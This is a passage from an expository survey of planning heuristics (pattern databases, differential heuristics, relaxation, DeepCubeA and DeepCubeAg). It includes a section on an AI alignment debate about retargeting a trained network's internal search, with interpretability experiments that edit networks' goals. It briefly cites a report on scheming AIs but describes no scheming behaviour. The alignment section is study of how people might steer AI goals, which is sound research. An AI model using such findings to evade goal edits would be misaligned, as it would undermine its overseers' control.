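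In the earlier example of a robot alone in four rooms, the outdated distances to D (3, 2, 1 and 0) misled A* when the goal changed to A. But if the program treats D as a pivot, the same numbers give |2 − 3| = 1 as the distance from room B to A, which is correct. Subtracting the old distances in this way gives the exact distance to any goal room on the line, however long the line is.

A pattern database can sometimes be reused in the same way. The old package table for "package in D" has the entries 2, 2, 2, 0 and 1 for A, B, C, D and held. Taking the absolute difference between each entry and the entry for A gives 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which are admissible estimates for "package in A". The correct table for the new goal has 0, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the reused table underestimates the distances from B and C but is exact for the other entries.

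The accuracy of the estimate depends on where the pivot is. If B is the only pivot, the estimated distance between rooms A and C is 0 because both are one step from B, although they are two steps from each other. A pivot works best when one of the two states lies on a shortest path from the pivot to the other, which is more likely if the pivot is at the edge of the map. Sturtevant and colleagues start from a random state, choose the state farthest from it as the first pivot, and place each further pivot as far as possible from the existing ones.

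They tested the method on a map of small rooms with 206,720 reachable squares, comparing it with octile distance, the length of the route if there were no walls. These are averages over 640 searches:

| Heuristic | Stored distances | Estimate at the start | States expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| octile distance | none | 306.83 | 21,686 |
| 10 pivots | 2 million | 370.34 | 3,440 |
| 125 pivots | 26 million | 382.04 | 760 |
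| all pairs | 21 billion | 384.59 | about 385 |

With 125 pivots, the program stores about a thousandth of the full table and expands about twice the minimum number of states. Searches were fastest with 80 pivots, taking 13 times less time than with octile distance. With 125 pivots they were only 12 times faster, because each estimate requires a subtraction for every pivot. Across all the test domains, true-distance heuristics made searches 6 to 14 times faster and gave most of the benefit of an all-pairs table with less than 1% of the memory.

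### Large state spaces and goals with many states

The table has k entries for every state, so the state space has to be small enough to enumerate. For the 15-puzzle, a table with one pivot and one byte per entry would take about 10 terabytes.

Even when the table fits, it may not help much. *Abstraction-Based Heuristics with True Distance Computations* (Felner, Barer and colleagues, 2009) tested differential heuristics on the 8-puzzle, which has 181,440 reachable states. With Manhattan distance alone, each search generated 3,000 states. Adding 10 pivots reduced this only to 2,570, and 200 pivots reduced it to 833.

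They explain the weakness with a related method, the canonical heuristic. It stores the distance between every pair of pivots, but for each other state it stores only the nearest pivot and the distance to it. To estimate the distance from s to g, it takes the distance between their nearest pivots and subtracts the distance from each state to its own nearest pivot.

Suppose a map has a million locations and is about 1,000 steps across. With 1,000 pivots, a typical location is about 32 steps from its nearest pivot, so the subtraction reduces an estimate of several hundred only slightly. In a puzzle with a million states, where each state leads to ten new ones, most states are about six moves apart and about three moves from their nearest pivot, so subtracting three twice from six gives an estimate of zero. Pattern databases work well on puzzles like this but poorly on maps, where a state is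 just a pair of coordinates and ignoring one leaves too little information.

A differential heuristic also requires the goal to be a single state. When several states satisfy the goal, the program can simply compute h(s,g) for each of them and take the minimum, which is still admissible. This is easy for "package in D", which four states satisfy. But in Gripper with 16 balls, a goal that mentions only one ball is true in about 4.5 million of the 10 million states, and the program would have to compute h(s,g) for all of them for every estimate.

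Another bound is faster to compute because it needs only one pass through the goal states. For each pivot, the program records the smallest and largest distance to any goal state. If a state's own distance from the pivot falls outside that range by x, its distance to the goal is at least x. This bound can be weak. With A as the pivot and charging points in A and D, the range is 0 to 3, so every room gets an estimate of 0, whereas checking the two goals separately gives the exact distance.

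### Relabelling and duality

Some puzzles have too many states to enumerate but are regular enough that one pattern database can be used for many goals. In the pancake puzzle, a state is a row of numbered items, and each move reverses the first few. The moves depend only on the items' positions, so renumbering the items the same way in two states doesn't change the distance between them.

Suppose a program has a table for the goal 1 2 3 4, but the new goal is 3 4 1 2 and the current state is 1 4 3 2. The program renames the items so that the new goal becomes the old one: 3 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 4. The current state becomes 3 2 1 4, which the program looks up in the table. Reversing the first three items solves both versions in one move.

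Renaming also lets a program use one table several times for the same goal. In *Dual Lookups in Pattern Databases*, Felner, Zahavi and colleagues (2005) built a 259 MB table for nine consecutive tokens in a version of the TopSpin puzzle, a ring of 17 tokens in which any four neighbours can be reversed. Because the ring looks the same from every token, this one table gives estimates for all 17 groups of nine consecutive tokens.

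They also used a less obvious symmetry, duality, which swaps the roles of items and positions. If position 1 holds item 2 in the original state, position 2 holds item 1 in the dual state. In the pancake puzzle, the dual of 2 3 1 4 is 3 1 2 4, and both are two moves from the goal, 1 2 3 4. The distances agree because applying the moves that solve the original state to the goal produces the dual state. Undoing those moves solves the dual in the same number of moves.

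The dual state may have a higher entry in the pattern database than the original state, and either entry is a valid lower bound. In TopSpin, replacing the ordinary lookup with a dual lookup reduced the average number of states generated from 40.0 million to 7.6 million. With four lookups of each type and a method for passing high estimates between neighbouring states, the search generated 82,606 states and ran 72 times faster. These tests show how much information a search can get from one table by using symmetry, but they all used the same goal.

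*Dual Search in Permutation State Spaces* (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2006) gives the conditions under which duality works. Every state must be an arrangement of the same set of items, the moves must rearrange positions regardless of which items are there, and each move must have an inverse of equal cost. In the simplest version, every move must also be possible in every state. Rubik's Cube and the pancake puzzle meet these conditions.

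Sliding-tile puzzles fail the last condition because a tile can move only into the empty square. The numbered tiles can swap roles with one another but not with the empty square, so Zahavi and colleagues use a separate table for each of its positions. The 24-puzzle would need 25 tables, but reflections and rotations of the board reduce that to seven. In the Towers of Hanoi, discs and pegs cannot swap roles because a peg can hold several discs.

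The delivery domain has even less symmetry. Its line of rooms looks the same from either end, so a complete table for "package in D" also works for "package in A" if the program reverses the order of the rooms. But no relabelling makes it work for "package in B", because relabelling does not change distances, and the farthest state from "package in D" is eight actions away while the farthest from "package in B" is seven. No relabelling turns "package in D" into "robot in D", because the rules for robots and packages differ.

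### Storage and recomputation compared

In the table below, N is the number of states in the problem, m the number of entries in a pattern database and k the number of pivots.

| Method | What it stores | Work for a new goal | Work per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern database | m distances to one goal | search the simplified problem again, and sometimes choose new variables | one lookup |
| h-max, h-add, h-FF | nothing | none | work through the relaxed problem's facts and actions |
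| HSPr (backward search) | one cost per fact, from one start | none | one addition per subgoal |
| Differential heuristic | kN exact distances | none for a single goal state; for a set, a pass through its states | k subtractions, or more for an exact minimum over a set |
| Pattern database with relabelling | m distances to a standard goal | find the renaming, if one exists | rename the state, then one lookup |

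A planner that faces a new goal in every problem usually has to choose between building a pattern database and computing a relaxation in each state. The HSP figures allow a rough comparison. If the heuristic takes 80% of the running time, a planner whose estimates took almost no time would process states five times as fast. Suppose computing each table entry takes about as long as processing one state at that faster speed, and the search generates n states with either heuristic. In units of that time, the relaxation takes 5n and a table with m entries takes m + n, so the table saves time on a single search when n is greater than m/4. For a table with 10 million entries, the search would have to generate more than 2.5 million states. In practice, the two heuristics rarely lead to searches of the same size, and the accuracy of the estimates can matter far more than their speed.

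## The argument over whether heuristics in trained systems depend on the goal

Whether a heuristic still works after the goal changes also matters in a debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that if a trained neural network contains a general search process, people could find it and give it a new goal. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that they would have to replace the search's heuristics as well. Both used A* as an example. The forum LessWrong later reprinted their exchange as *Highlights*.

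### Retargeting a search

Wentworth's proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", would use very good tools for reading a network's internal workings to find the network's own concept of the desired goal and its internal search process, then make that concept the search's goal. People would still have to choose a good goal. The proposal also assumes that the network has a recognizable concept of that goal and a search that accepts different goals.

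In a follow-up post, Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. A* qualifies within path-finding because it accepts any start and end point in a graph. Wentworth wrote the post partly because many readers had pictured search as generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. A* instead finds routes to intermediate points and uses its heuristic to decide which to pursue.

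Wentworth expects training to favour a single method that accepts many goals, because a network that faces many kinds of problem would need more parameters to store a separate method for each.

### Shah's objection and Wentworth's replies

Shah initially doubted retargetable search because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Shah also thought search was inefficient compared with heuristics. A network might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the useful work would go into proposing them, and changing the goal used to compare them might not change which plans the network proposes.

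Wentworth answered that search does not have to be brute force, and gave A* as an example. Shah thought A* made retargeting harder, because someone would have to change both the goal and the heuristic, and A* heuristics are "incredibly specific to the setting and goal".

Wentworth replied that relaxation generates heuristics automatically. Removing the walls from a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance to the exit. Wentworth also argued that heuristics tend to depend on the environment and not on the goal, since straight-line distance works for any pair of points. The follow-up post gives the example of a busy person, who benefits from picking a time slot first whether planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Limits on time, money and movement apply to many goals, so heuristics based on those limits should too.

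Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the system chooses a subgoal and a heuristic, calls A* as a subroutine, and carries out the result. In the second, the whole system is a single A* search with one built-in goal. Shah asked why training would keep the heuristics general in the second design, since the search only ever pursues one goal and goal-specific heuristics would make it faster.

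Wentworth had something closer to the first design in mind. A search can break a problem into smaller ones and call itself on each, so it needs to accept many goals even if the overall goal never changes. Retargeting the search would then mean changing only the goal given to the outermost call.

Shah partly conceded, agreeing that the original objection had mainly left out the recursive calls. Shah saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on this design, though more problems might appear once someone worked out the details. Shah still expected real systems to be much more tuned to their training domains, with search playing a smaller role. Wentworth had already agreed that much of the remaining work would lie in specifying the problem, and possibly in the subgoals and heuristics.

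In the delivery domain, suppose a network always delivers the package to D, but the package starts in A, B or C. The robot first has to reach the package, so a route-finding subroutine that accepts several destinations is useful even though the overall goal is fixed. But if the package never starts in A, routes to A are less useful to learn. The network could also learn a separate routine for each starting room instead of one that accepts several destinations. Recursion therefore favours a search that accepts the goals that come up as subgoals, which may be a much narrower set than the goals someone would later want to give the network.

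### What "goal-agnostic" can mean

Shah and Wentworth were both right about straight-line distance, in different senses. The formula is the same for every goal, but the values it gives change with the goal. For a robot at (0, 0), the estimate is 5 if the goal is at (3, 4) and 1 if it is at (0, 1). A "goal-agnostic" heuristic in Wentworth's sense is therefore goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes the goal as an input.

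If a trained network has learned the formula and represents the goal's coordinates separately, editing those coordinates updates every estimate. But if every training problem had its goal at (3, 4), the network could have learned the distances to that point directly. It would then behave identically in training but have no separate coordinates to edit.

Choosing a time slot first is a heuristic in a looser sense. It guides what a planner considers first but does not estimate the remaining cost. The nearest equivalent in classical planning is the choice of variables for a pattern database, which often depends on the goal. Differential heuristics support Wentworth better, because the distances they store depend only on the map.

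### What relaxation costs

Relaxation can produce a heuristic for any goal, but computing the heuristic may take more work than it saves. In *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates* (1984), Valtorta considered a program that calculates each estimate by searching a relaxed version of the problem without a heuristic. Across both searches, the program expands at least as many states as a blind search of the original problem would. For example, a maze solver would save nothing by removing the walls and searching the open grid for every estimate. Straight-line distance avoids this problem because it is calculated with a formula, and the delete-relaxation heuristics in HSP and FF avoid it because they work through facts and actions instead of searching states.

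Holte, Perez and colleagues, in *Hierarchical A\** (1996), got around Valtorta's result in another way, by merging groups of states into single states. On a 100 × 100 grid, for example, a blind search for the shortest path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right has to expand 4,950 squares. Dropping the vertical coordinate turns the grid into a line of 100 squares. One search along this line gives a perfect heuristic for searching the full grid, and the two searches together expand only about 200 states.

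How much search the heuristic saves depends on the goal. If the goal moves to the top-left corner, ignoring the vertical coordinate makes the start and the goal look identical. The program can still calculate an admissible estimate for every square, but A* must expand at least 2,500 squares. A heuristic generator can accept every goal and still rely on a simplification that suits only some of them.

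Holte and colleagues also had to stop the program from repeating work. Their first version ran a new search of the simplified problem whenever it needed an estimate it had not already stored. On the Towers of Hanoi, it expanded over 17 times as many states as blind search. Later versions kept more of the distances and paths from each search and reused them until the goal changed. The best of these beat blind search on five of eight test problems, and on all eight once the program merged states into larger groups. This generator accepts any goal, but much of its efficiency comes from values stored for the current one.

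### Cached solutions

Wentworth argues that cached solutions mostly speed up a search without steering it, so he treats them separately from heuristics. This is true of a remembered route from A to D, which the program can reuse whenever the same subproblem comes up, whatever the overall goal is.

A pattern database is also a cache, but it steers the search, because A* uses the stored distances to decide which state to expand next. The paths that Holte and colleagues stored served as both a cache and a heuristic, since the search could reuse a known path instead of finding it again and could use the path's length as the exact remaining distance.

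Another commenter on Wentworth's first post made a similar point about the chess engine Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its heuristics for judging who is winning would no longer help. Its endgame tables, which list the outcomes of positions with few pieces, would have to be recomputed. Someone agreed that specialized systems would contain such heuristics but replied that the most dangerous systems would be general ones. The commenter answered that general systems are also better at some goals than others, so a retargeted system might work but lose to competitors.

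### Three things a network might contain

The exchange leaves open at least three kinds of heuristic that a network might contain: a heuristic generator, a goal-conditioned function h(s,g), or values for one goal. Editing only the network's representation of the goal, with its weights and the rest of its input unchanged, should produce different results depending on which kind it contains.

| What the network contains | New goal similar to the training goals | New goal unlike the training goals |
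|---|---|---|
| Heuristic generator | pursues the new goal | still pursues it, if the generator can represent it |
| Goal-conditioned function | pursues the new goal | estimates become unreliable |
| Values for one goal | still heads for the old goal | still heads for the old goal |

A generator and a goal-conditioned function can behave identically on familiar goals, so telling them apart requires testing on unfamiliar ones. Even those tests may be inconclusive, because a goal-conditioned function might happen to generalize well, and a generator might use a simplification that doesn't suit the new goal.

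If the network stores values for one goal but also has a separate goal test, it might reach the new goal eventually, as A* did with outdated values in the delivery domain. But a network with a fixed amount of computation per move may not be able to search long enough.

A failed edit can also be misleading. The network may hold several copies of the goal, and the edit may have changed only one. Researchers can check for this by comparing the edited network with one that receives the new goal through its ordinary input. Or a generator in the network may still be using cached values for the old goal, which researchers can check by making the edit before the network starts to plan.

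### What the analogy can show

Classical planners show which designs are possible. HSP pursues a new goal when someone changes only the goal description, so a search can be retargetable and still have useful heuristics. A* can accept any goal, but when it uses a pattern database, it depends on heuristic values computed for a single goal. These examples rule out both the claim that heuristics must be general and the claim that they must be goal-specific.

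These planning systems cannot show which design training will produce. Programmers chose to separate the goal, the heuristic and the search, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights together and need not keep these parts separate.

In classical planning, a pattern database is worth building when many searches share a goal, while a generator is more useful when each problem has a new one. If training involves a similar trade-off, a testable prediction is that a network trained on one goal for millions of episodes will tend to learn values for that goal, while one given a different goal in each episode will tend to learn something more general.

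Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). People discussing alignment often picture an AI as a "goal slot" attached to an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness and contrasts it with a messy kind, in which goals, beliefs and skills are tangled together in local heuristics. Varied tasks favour explicit reasoning about goals, while the need for speed in a limited range of situations favours local heuristics. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons out every trade, even though the same rules would fail in cryptocurrency markets. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman systems to remain partly messy, in which case changing what they pursue could mean changing much more than the contents of a goal slot.

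### Evidence from trained networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried directly editing a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success as the average probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695 per step, the network would follow a whole ten-step direct path only about 3%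 of the time, though it could still reach the square by a less direct route.

The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the 11 channels were probably not the network's only record of where the cheese was. The results look most like the product of a fixed preference for the corner combined with a function that takes the cheese's position as an input, and the network could produce them without containing a search.

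A network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing game, provides better evidence of search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network plans. The network extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and abandons paths that run into obstacles. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position. Erasing the stored plans from the channels that held them reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The paper compares the activations in these channels to a value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network uses them to choose between paths.

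The network calculates these values afresh for each level, which makes it resemble a heuristic generator. The trade-off from classical planning would suggest this, since the targets are in different places in different levels. But the goal is always to put boxes on targets, so the network's success with new layouts is not evidence that it could pursue another kind of goal. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the planned box movements directly, without changing the goal, and got the network to take a different action in 86.3% of cases.

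*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent* describes an attempt to apply Wentworth's proposal to an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The author hoped that rewarding the agent for many different achievements would encourage a reusable planning process. The author trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's next achievement or target from its activations, but they did no better than classifiers that used the game state directly. The author also added the directions found by the first classifiers to the agent's activations, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

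Changing the weights worked better. The author retrained copies of the agent for single goals, such as killing cows or making torches, then transferred only the most-changed weights back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough to match the retrained copies. Different goals used partly different sets of weights, and the author found no common component that could accept an arbitrary goal. This result is closest to separate values for separate goals, although each new goal required changing only a small part of the network. It also counts against a simple version of the trade-off, because training with many rewards did not produce a detectable goal input, possibly because the agent never had to follow an instruction about which reward to pursue.

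A smaller experiment, *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent*, alternated between rewarding an agent for picking up a blue key and rewarding it for picking up a purple one. The agent eventually learned to switch within 15 rounds of training, fewer than it had first needed to learn either task, so some of what it had learned evidently helped with both. But its weights had to change at every switch, so the experiment shows that the agent could retrain quickly, not that it had a goal someone could edit.

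In larger models, information about the goal may spread to many places before an edit reaches it. *Editing the Goal* (2026) uses a method that can detect this in π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The paper first replaces the activations for the goal word with those produced under a different instruction, then replaces those for the whole instruction, and finally those for the camera images as well. If only the larger replacements redirect the robot, other activations also carried information about the goal.

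The debate resumed after OpenAI released its o-series models, which use extra computation to reason before they answer. One commenter argued that if such a system generates many candidate solutions and an evaluator picks the best, people could retarget it by replacing the evaluator. Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to redirect through a prompt or an evaluator, but did not regard this as evidence that the network explicitly represents a goal. Shah still seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would represent goals this way, and was uncertain about later superintelligent systems.

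Replacing only the evaluator is like changing the goal test in A* and keeping the old heuristic. The system will identify a good answer to the new problem if it generates one, but it may keep generating answers to the old problem. Putting the new goal in the prompt can change which answers it generates if the network has learned to use the goal as an input.

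## Experiments that change only the goal

A network can use the goal as an input only if it is given goals during training. Research on puzzles has produced a network trained for a single goal and a very similar one trained to accept many. Both guide the same kind of search on the same puzzles, so comparing their results gives a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by making the goal changeable.

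### A network trained for one goal

*Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepCubeA, a program that solves the Rubik's Cube, sliding-tile puzzles and several others. DeepCubeA trains a neural network to estimate h(s), the number of moves left, and uses the network as the heuristic in weighted A*.

No one gives the network the correct distances. It learns them through Bellman updates, which bring each state's estimate into line with the estimates of its neighbours:

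new h(s) = 0 if s is the goal, and otherwise min over actions a of [c(s,a) + h(s′)],

where c(s,a) is the cost of the action and s′ is the state it leads to. Take a robot alone in the four rooms A, B, C and D, with D as the goal and every estimate starting at 0. After one round of updates the estimates are 1, 1, 1 and 0. After two rounds they are 2, 2, 1 and 0, and after three they are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is correct. The correct values spread outward from the goal, one step per round.

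The cube has too many states for a table, so DeepCubeA adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between h(s) and its updated value. It computes the updated values with a second copy of the weights, refreshed only occasionally to keep training stable. The training states come from scrambling the solved cube with 1 to 30 random moves, so some are close enough to the goal for correct values to start spreading. Training took 36 hours and 10 billion examples.

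The goal affects this process in two places, since the update sets the goal's value to 0 and the scrambles start from it. The goal is not part of the network's input, so changing it requires changing the weights. Agostinelli's *Opportunities and Challenges for Domain-Independent Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a limitation of DeepCubeA and adds that changing the puzzle's rules also requires retraining.

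The old values are not necessarily a useful starting point for the new goal. If the robot's goal changes from D to A, the estimates for A, B, C and D develop as follows:

| Round | Starting from zeros | Starting from the old values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

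Starting from the old values takes one round longer than starting from nothing. A neural network might do better than this table, because some of what it has learned, such as how moves rearrange the pieces, could help with any goal.

DeepCubeA works well for its one goal. It solved all 1,000 scrambled cubes in the test set and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Another 36.4% of the solutions were two moves too long, and 3.3% were four moves too long. The heuristic is not admissible. It overestimated the distance on about a third of 100,000 test states, though by more than one move in only 2.6% of cases. More recently, Futuhi and Sturtevant added a term to the training objective that enforces admissibility and got nearly admissible estimates on the cube. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) has the same aim but uses reinforcement learning,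 without a set of optimal solutions to learn from.

### One network per planning problem

Planning researchers applied the fixed-goal design to standard benchmarks by training a separate network for each problem. Each network takes as input a list of the facts true in the current state. It has to work for many starting states but only one goal.

The methods differ mainly in where the training states and their distances come from. *Sampling from Pre-Images to Learn Heuristic Functions for Classical Planning* (O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier methods. Ferber, Helmert and Hoffmann (2020) had an ordinary planner solve a problem from many starting states, then trained the network on the states along its plans. This works only for problems that the planner can already solve. In later work, Ferber and colleagues instead took random steps backward from the goal, used the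 current network to help solve the resulting states, and trained on the solutions. Once the program could solve 95% of these states, it doubled the maximum length of the backward walks.

O'Toole and colleagues skip the solving step and work backward from the goal. Undoing the action "put down the package in D" turns the goal "package in D" into the condition "robot in D and holding the package", which is one action from the goal. Undoing a move then gives "robot in C and holding the package", which is at most two actions from the goal. Their program takes five backward walks of 500 steps each and picks states that satisfy the conditions it reaches. Each state's label is the smallest number of steps at which it satisfies one of these conditions. Half of the training states are random, and any that satisfy none of the conditions get the label 501. Adding the random states improved the results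 more than changing any other setting they tested.

They tested the networks on problems that greedy best-first search with h-FF could not solve within 15 minutes. For each problem, they trained ten networks, kept the best one and tested it from 50 new starting states. A version that prefers varied backward walks solved 39.2% of these tests, compared with 20.6% for the planner-taught networks and 18.1% for the 2021 version of the backward method. Training the ten networks took about seven hours per problem, compared with 112 hours for the backward method. But h-FF, which needs no training and works for any goal, solved 25.4%, and the classical planner LAMA solved 71.5%.

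In *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning*, Bettker, Minini and colleagues (2022) studied why some training sets work better than others. Even perfect distances were not enough when the training states were poorly spread across the state space. Their improved sampling methods raised mean coverage, the share of test problems solved, by more than 30% over a baseline network. They also note that earlier networks of this type had not beaten a simple count of unmet goal facts, the estimate that *STRIPS* used.

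### Making the goal an input

Goal-conditioned networks, such as the universal value functions of Schaul and colleagues, need training examples for many goals, which can be hard to collect if most attempts fail. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with hindsight experience replay, also known as hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as if its goal had been a state that it did reach. If a robot is supposed to deliver a package to D but puts it down in C, it has still produced a valid example of how to get the package to C.

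Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal (2024) note in *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* that research in this tradition mainly used single states as goals. When many states satisfy a goal, networks that take a single state as the goal have the same problem as differential heuristics, because they must evaluate all of those states, or a representative sample, for every estimate.

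Their program, DeepCubeAg, extends DeepCubeA by training the network on goals that are sets of facts. It creates each training example in four steps:

1. Generate a random starting state s.
2. Take a random number of random actions, up to 30 on the Rubik's Cube and up to 1,000 on the other puzzles.
3. List the facts that are true in the final state, such as the colour at each position on the cube.
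4. Remove some of these facts at random. The remaining facts are the goal G, which the final state is certain to satisfy.

The network then learns from the same kind of update as before, except that G appears throughout:

target(s,G) = 0 if s satisfies G, and otherwise min over a of [c(s,a) + h⁻(s′,G)],

loss = (target(s,G) − h(s,G))²,

where h⁻ is the occasionally refreshed copy of the network.

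The formula does not use the length of the random walk, because that length is a poor guide to distance. Suppose the robot starts in A with the package in B. It walks to B, picks up the package, carries it to C, puts it down, walks to D and comes back to C. After these six actions, the final facts are "robot in C" and "package in C". A goal with both facts is four actions from the start, as is "package in C" alone, while "robot in C" alone is two actions away. If the program removes both facts, the goal is empty and the distance is 0. A single walk can therefore provide examples for several goals with different distances.

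For the cube, the goal input gives the desired colour at each of the 54 sticker positions or marks it as unspecified. One evaluation then estimates the distance to the nearest state that matches the goal, however many states match.

### The price on the usual goal

Agostinelli and colleagues ran DeepCubeAg on the same test states as DeepCubeA, with the usual solved position as the goal. Solvers that use pattern databases supplied the shortest solutions for comparison. Every solver in this table solved every test state.

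| Puzzle | Solver | Shortest solutions found | Mean length | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | pattern databases | 100% | 20.67 | 2.20 |
| | DeepCubeA | 60.3% | 21.50 | 24.22 |
| | DeepCubeAg | 35.0% | 22.03 | 41.99 |
| 15-puzzle | pattern databases | 100% | 52.02 | 0.002 |
| | DeepCubeA | 99.4% | 52.03 | 10.28 |
| | DeepCubeAg | 100% | 52.02 | 2.61 |
| 24-puzzle | pattern databases | 100% | 89.41 | 4,239.54 |
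| | DeepCubeA | 96.98% | 89.49 | 19.33 |
| | DeepCubeAg | 55.24% | 90.47 | 5.22 |

The share of shortest solutions fell sharply on two of the three puzzles, but solutions became only slightly longer. DeepCubeAg's solutions were about half a move longer than DeepCubeA's on the cube and about one move longer on the 24-puzzle. DeepCubeAg matched the optimal solver on the 15-puzzle.

DeepCubeAg also faced a harder test on the cube than the table suggests, because it almost certainly never trained on the complete solved cube as a goal. DeepCubeA trained on that goal 10 billion times. DeepCubeAg trained on about 20 billion examples, but if its random walks ended in roughly random states, the chance that any ended in the solved state was about one in two billion.

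The pattern databases were fastest on the cube and the 15-puzzle, and they guarantee a shortest solution. The cube solver also uses specialized mathematics and 182 GB of tables, whereas DeepCubeA's network takes up 0.06 GB. On the 24-puzzle, DeepCubeA was hundreds of times faster. The pattern-database solver took five days on one position, while DeepCubeA never needed more than about two minutes. These times are not directly comparable, though, because the pattern-database solvers had to prove that their solutions were the shortest. A closer comparison on the cube used both heuristics in the same weighted search. DeepCubeA's network led to shorter solutions and fewer generated states than Korf's pattern databases.

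### What else changed

The two networks have almost the same architecture apart from the goal input, but their training and search differed in other ways:

| | DeepCubeA | DeepCubeAg |
|---|---|---|
| Training iterations | 1 million | 2 million (cube and 15-puzzle), 4 million (24-puzzle) |
| Refreshes the copy of the weights when | the training error is low enough | the network solves more test states without search |
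| States expanded at a time, cube | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| States expanded at a time, tile puzzles | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| States generated per search, cube | 6.62 million | 2.44 million |
| States generated per search, 24-puzzle | 6.44 million | 0.34 million |

Both programs take many states from the queue at a time so that graphics processors can evaluate them together. In the DeepCubeA experiments, larger batches generally gave shorter solutions, so DeepCubeA used twice the batch size for the tile puzzles. DeepCubeAg used batches a twentieth of that size and generated 19 times fewer states on the 24-puzzle, so some of the drop from 96.98% to 55.24% may be unrelated to the goal input.

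The cube is a better comparison because the batch size was the same, but search settings also affect solution length there. In another experiment, DeepCubeAg solved 100 of the same scrambled cubes with batches of 1,000 and a limit of 50 rounds. Its mean solution length was 24.41 moves, compared with 22.03 in the main test. The search settings therefore changed the mean by more than two moves, while the two networks differed by only half a move.

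The extra training, by contrast, favors DeepCubeAg, which might have done worse with the same number of iterations as DeepCubeA. A cleaner experiment would give both networks the same amount of training and let both searches generate the same number of states. It would also use several goals, with a separate fixed-goal network for each.

Even with these uncertainties, training one goal-conditioned network takes less computation than training a separate network for each goal once there are more than a few goals. If an iteration takes about the same computation for both designs, training DeepCubeAg on the cube takes as much as training two fixed-goal networks, so it saves computation from the third goal onward. On the 24-puzzle, it does so from the fifth.

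Sokoban is a weak test of how much performance is lost by generalizing across goals, because neither network was tied to a single layout of targets. The targets differ from level to level, so DeepCubeA already received their positions as input. DeepCubeA and DeepCubeAg both solved all 1,000 test levels, and DeepCubeAg's solutions were slightly shorter, averaging 32.02 moves against 32.88.

### Random goals

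To test DeepCubeAg on unfamiliar goals, Agostinelli and colleagues created 500 problems for each of the cube, the 15-puzzle and the 24-puzzle. For each problem, they took between 1,000 and 10,000 random steps from a random start and kept a random subset of the facts in the final state as the goal. They left DeepCubeA out because it would have needed more than a day of training for each goal.

The paper compared DeepCubeAg with Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, which ran A* with three different heuristics. Each solver had 200 seconds per problem. The table gives Fast Downward's best result among the three heuristics.

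| Puzzle | DeepCubeAg, random goals | Fast Downward, random goals | Fast Downward, usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 99.4% | 33.8% | 0% |
| 15-puzzle | 100% | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| 24-puzzle | 99.6% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

DeepCubeAg failed on five of the 1,500 problems, which is strong evidence that one set of weights can work for many goals. But some of the goals were easy. A random subset can contain only a few facts, or none, so that the starting state already satisfies the goal. Fast Downward solved no cubes with the usual goal but solved about a third of the random cube problems, with plans averaging six to eight moves. DeepCubeAg's own solutions averaged 15.22 moves on the random cube problems and 22.03 with the usual goal. The share solved would be more informative if broken down by the number of facts in the goal.

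The results also do not show how close DeepCubeAg's solutions to these problems were to the shortest ones, because the optimal solvers were not run on random goals. Its loss of solution quality was therefore measured on only one goal per puzzle.

Fast Downward was at some disadvantage. It ran A*, which favors short plans, while greedy best-first search often finds a plan much sooner. It also ran on a single processor core, while DeepCubeAg had two graphics processors and a long period of training that was not counted in its solving time. On Sokoban, where both programs solved every level, Fast Downward with the h-FF heuristic averaged 0.32 seconds and DeepCubeAg averaged 0.95.

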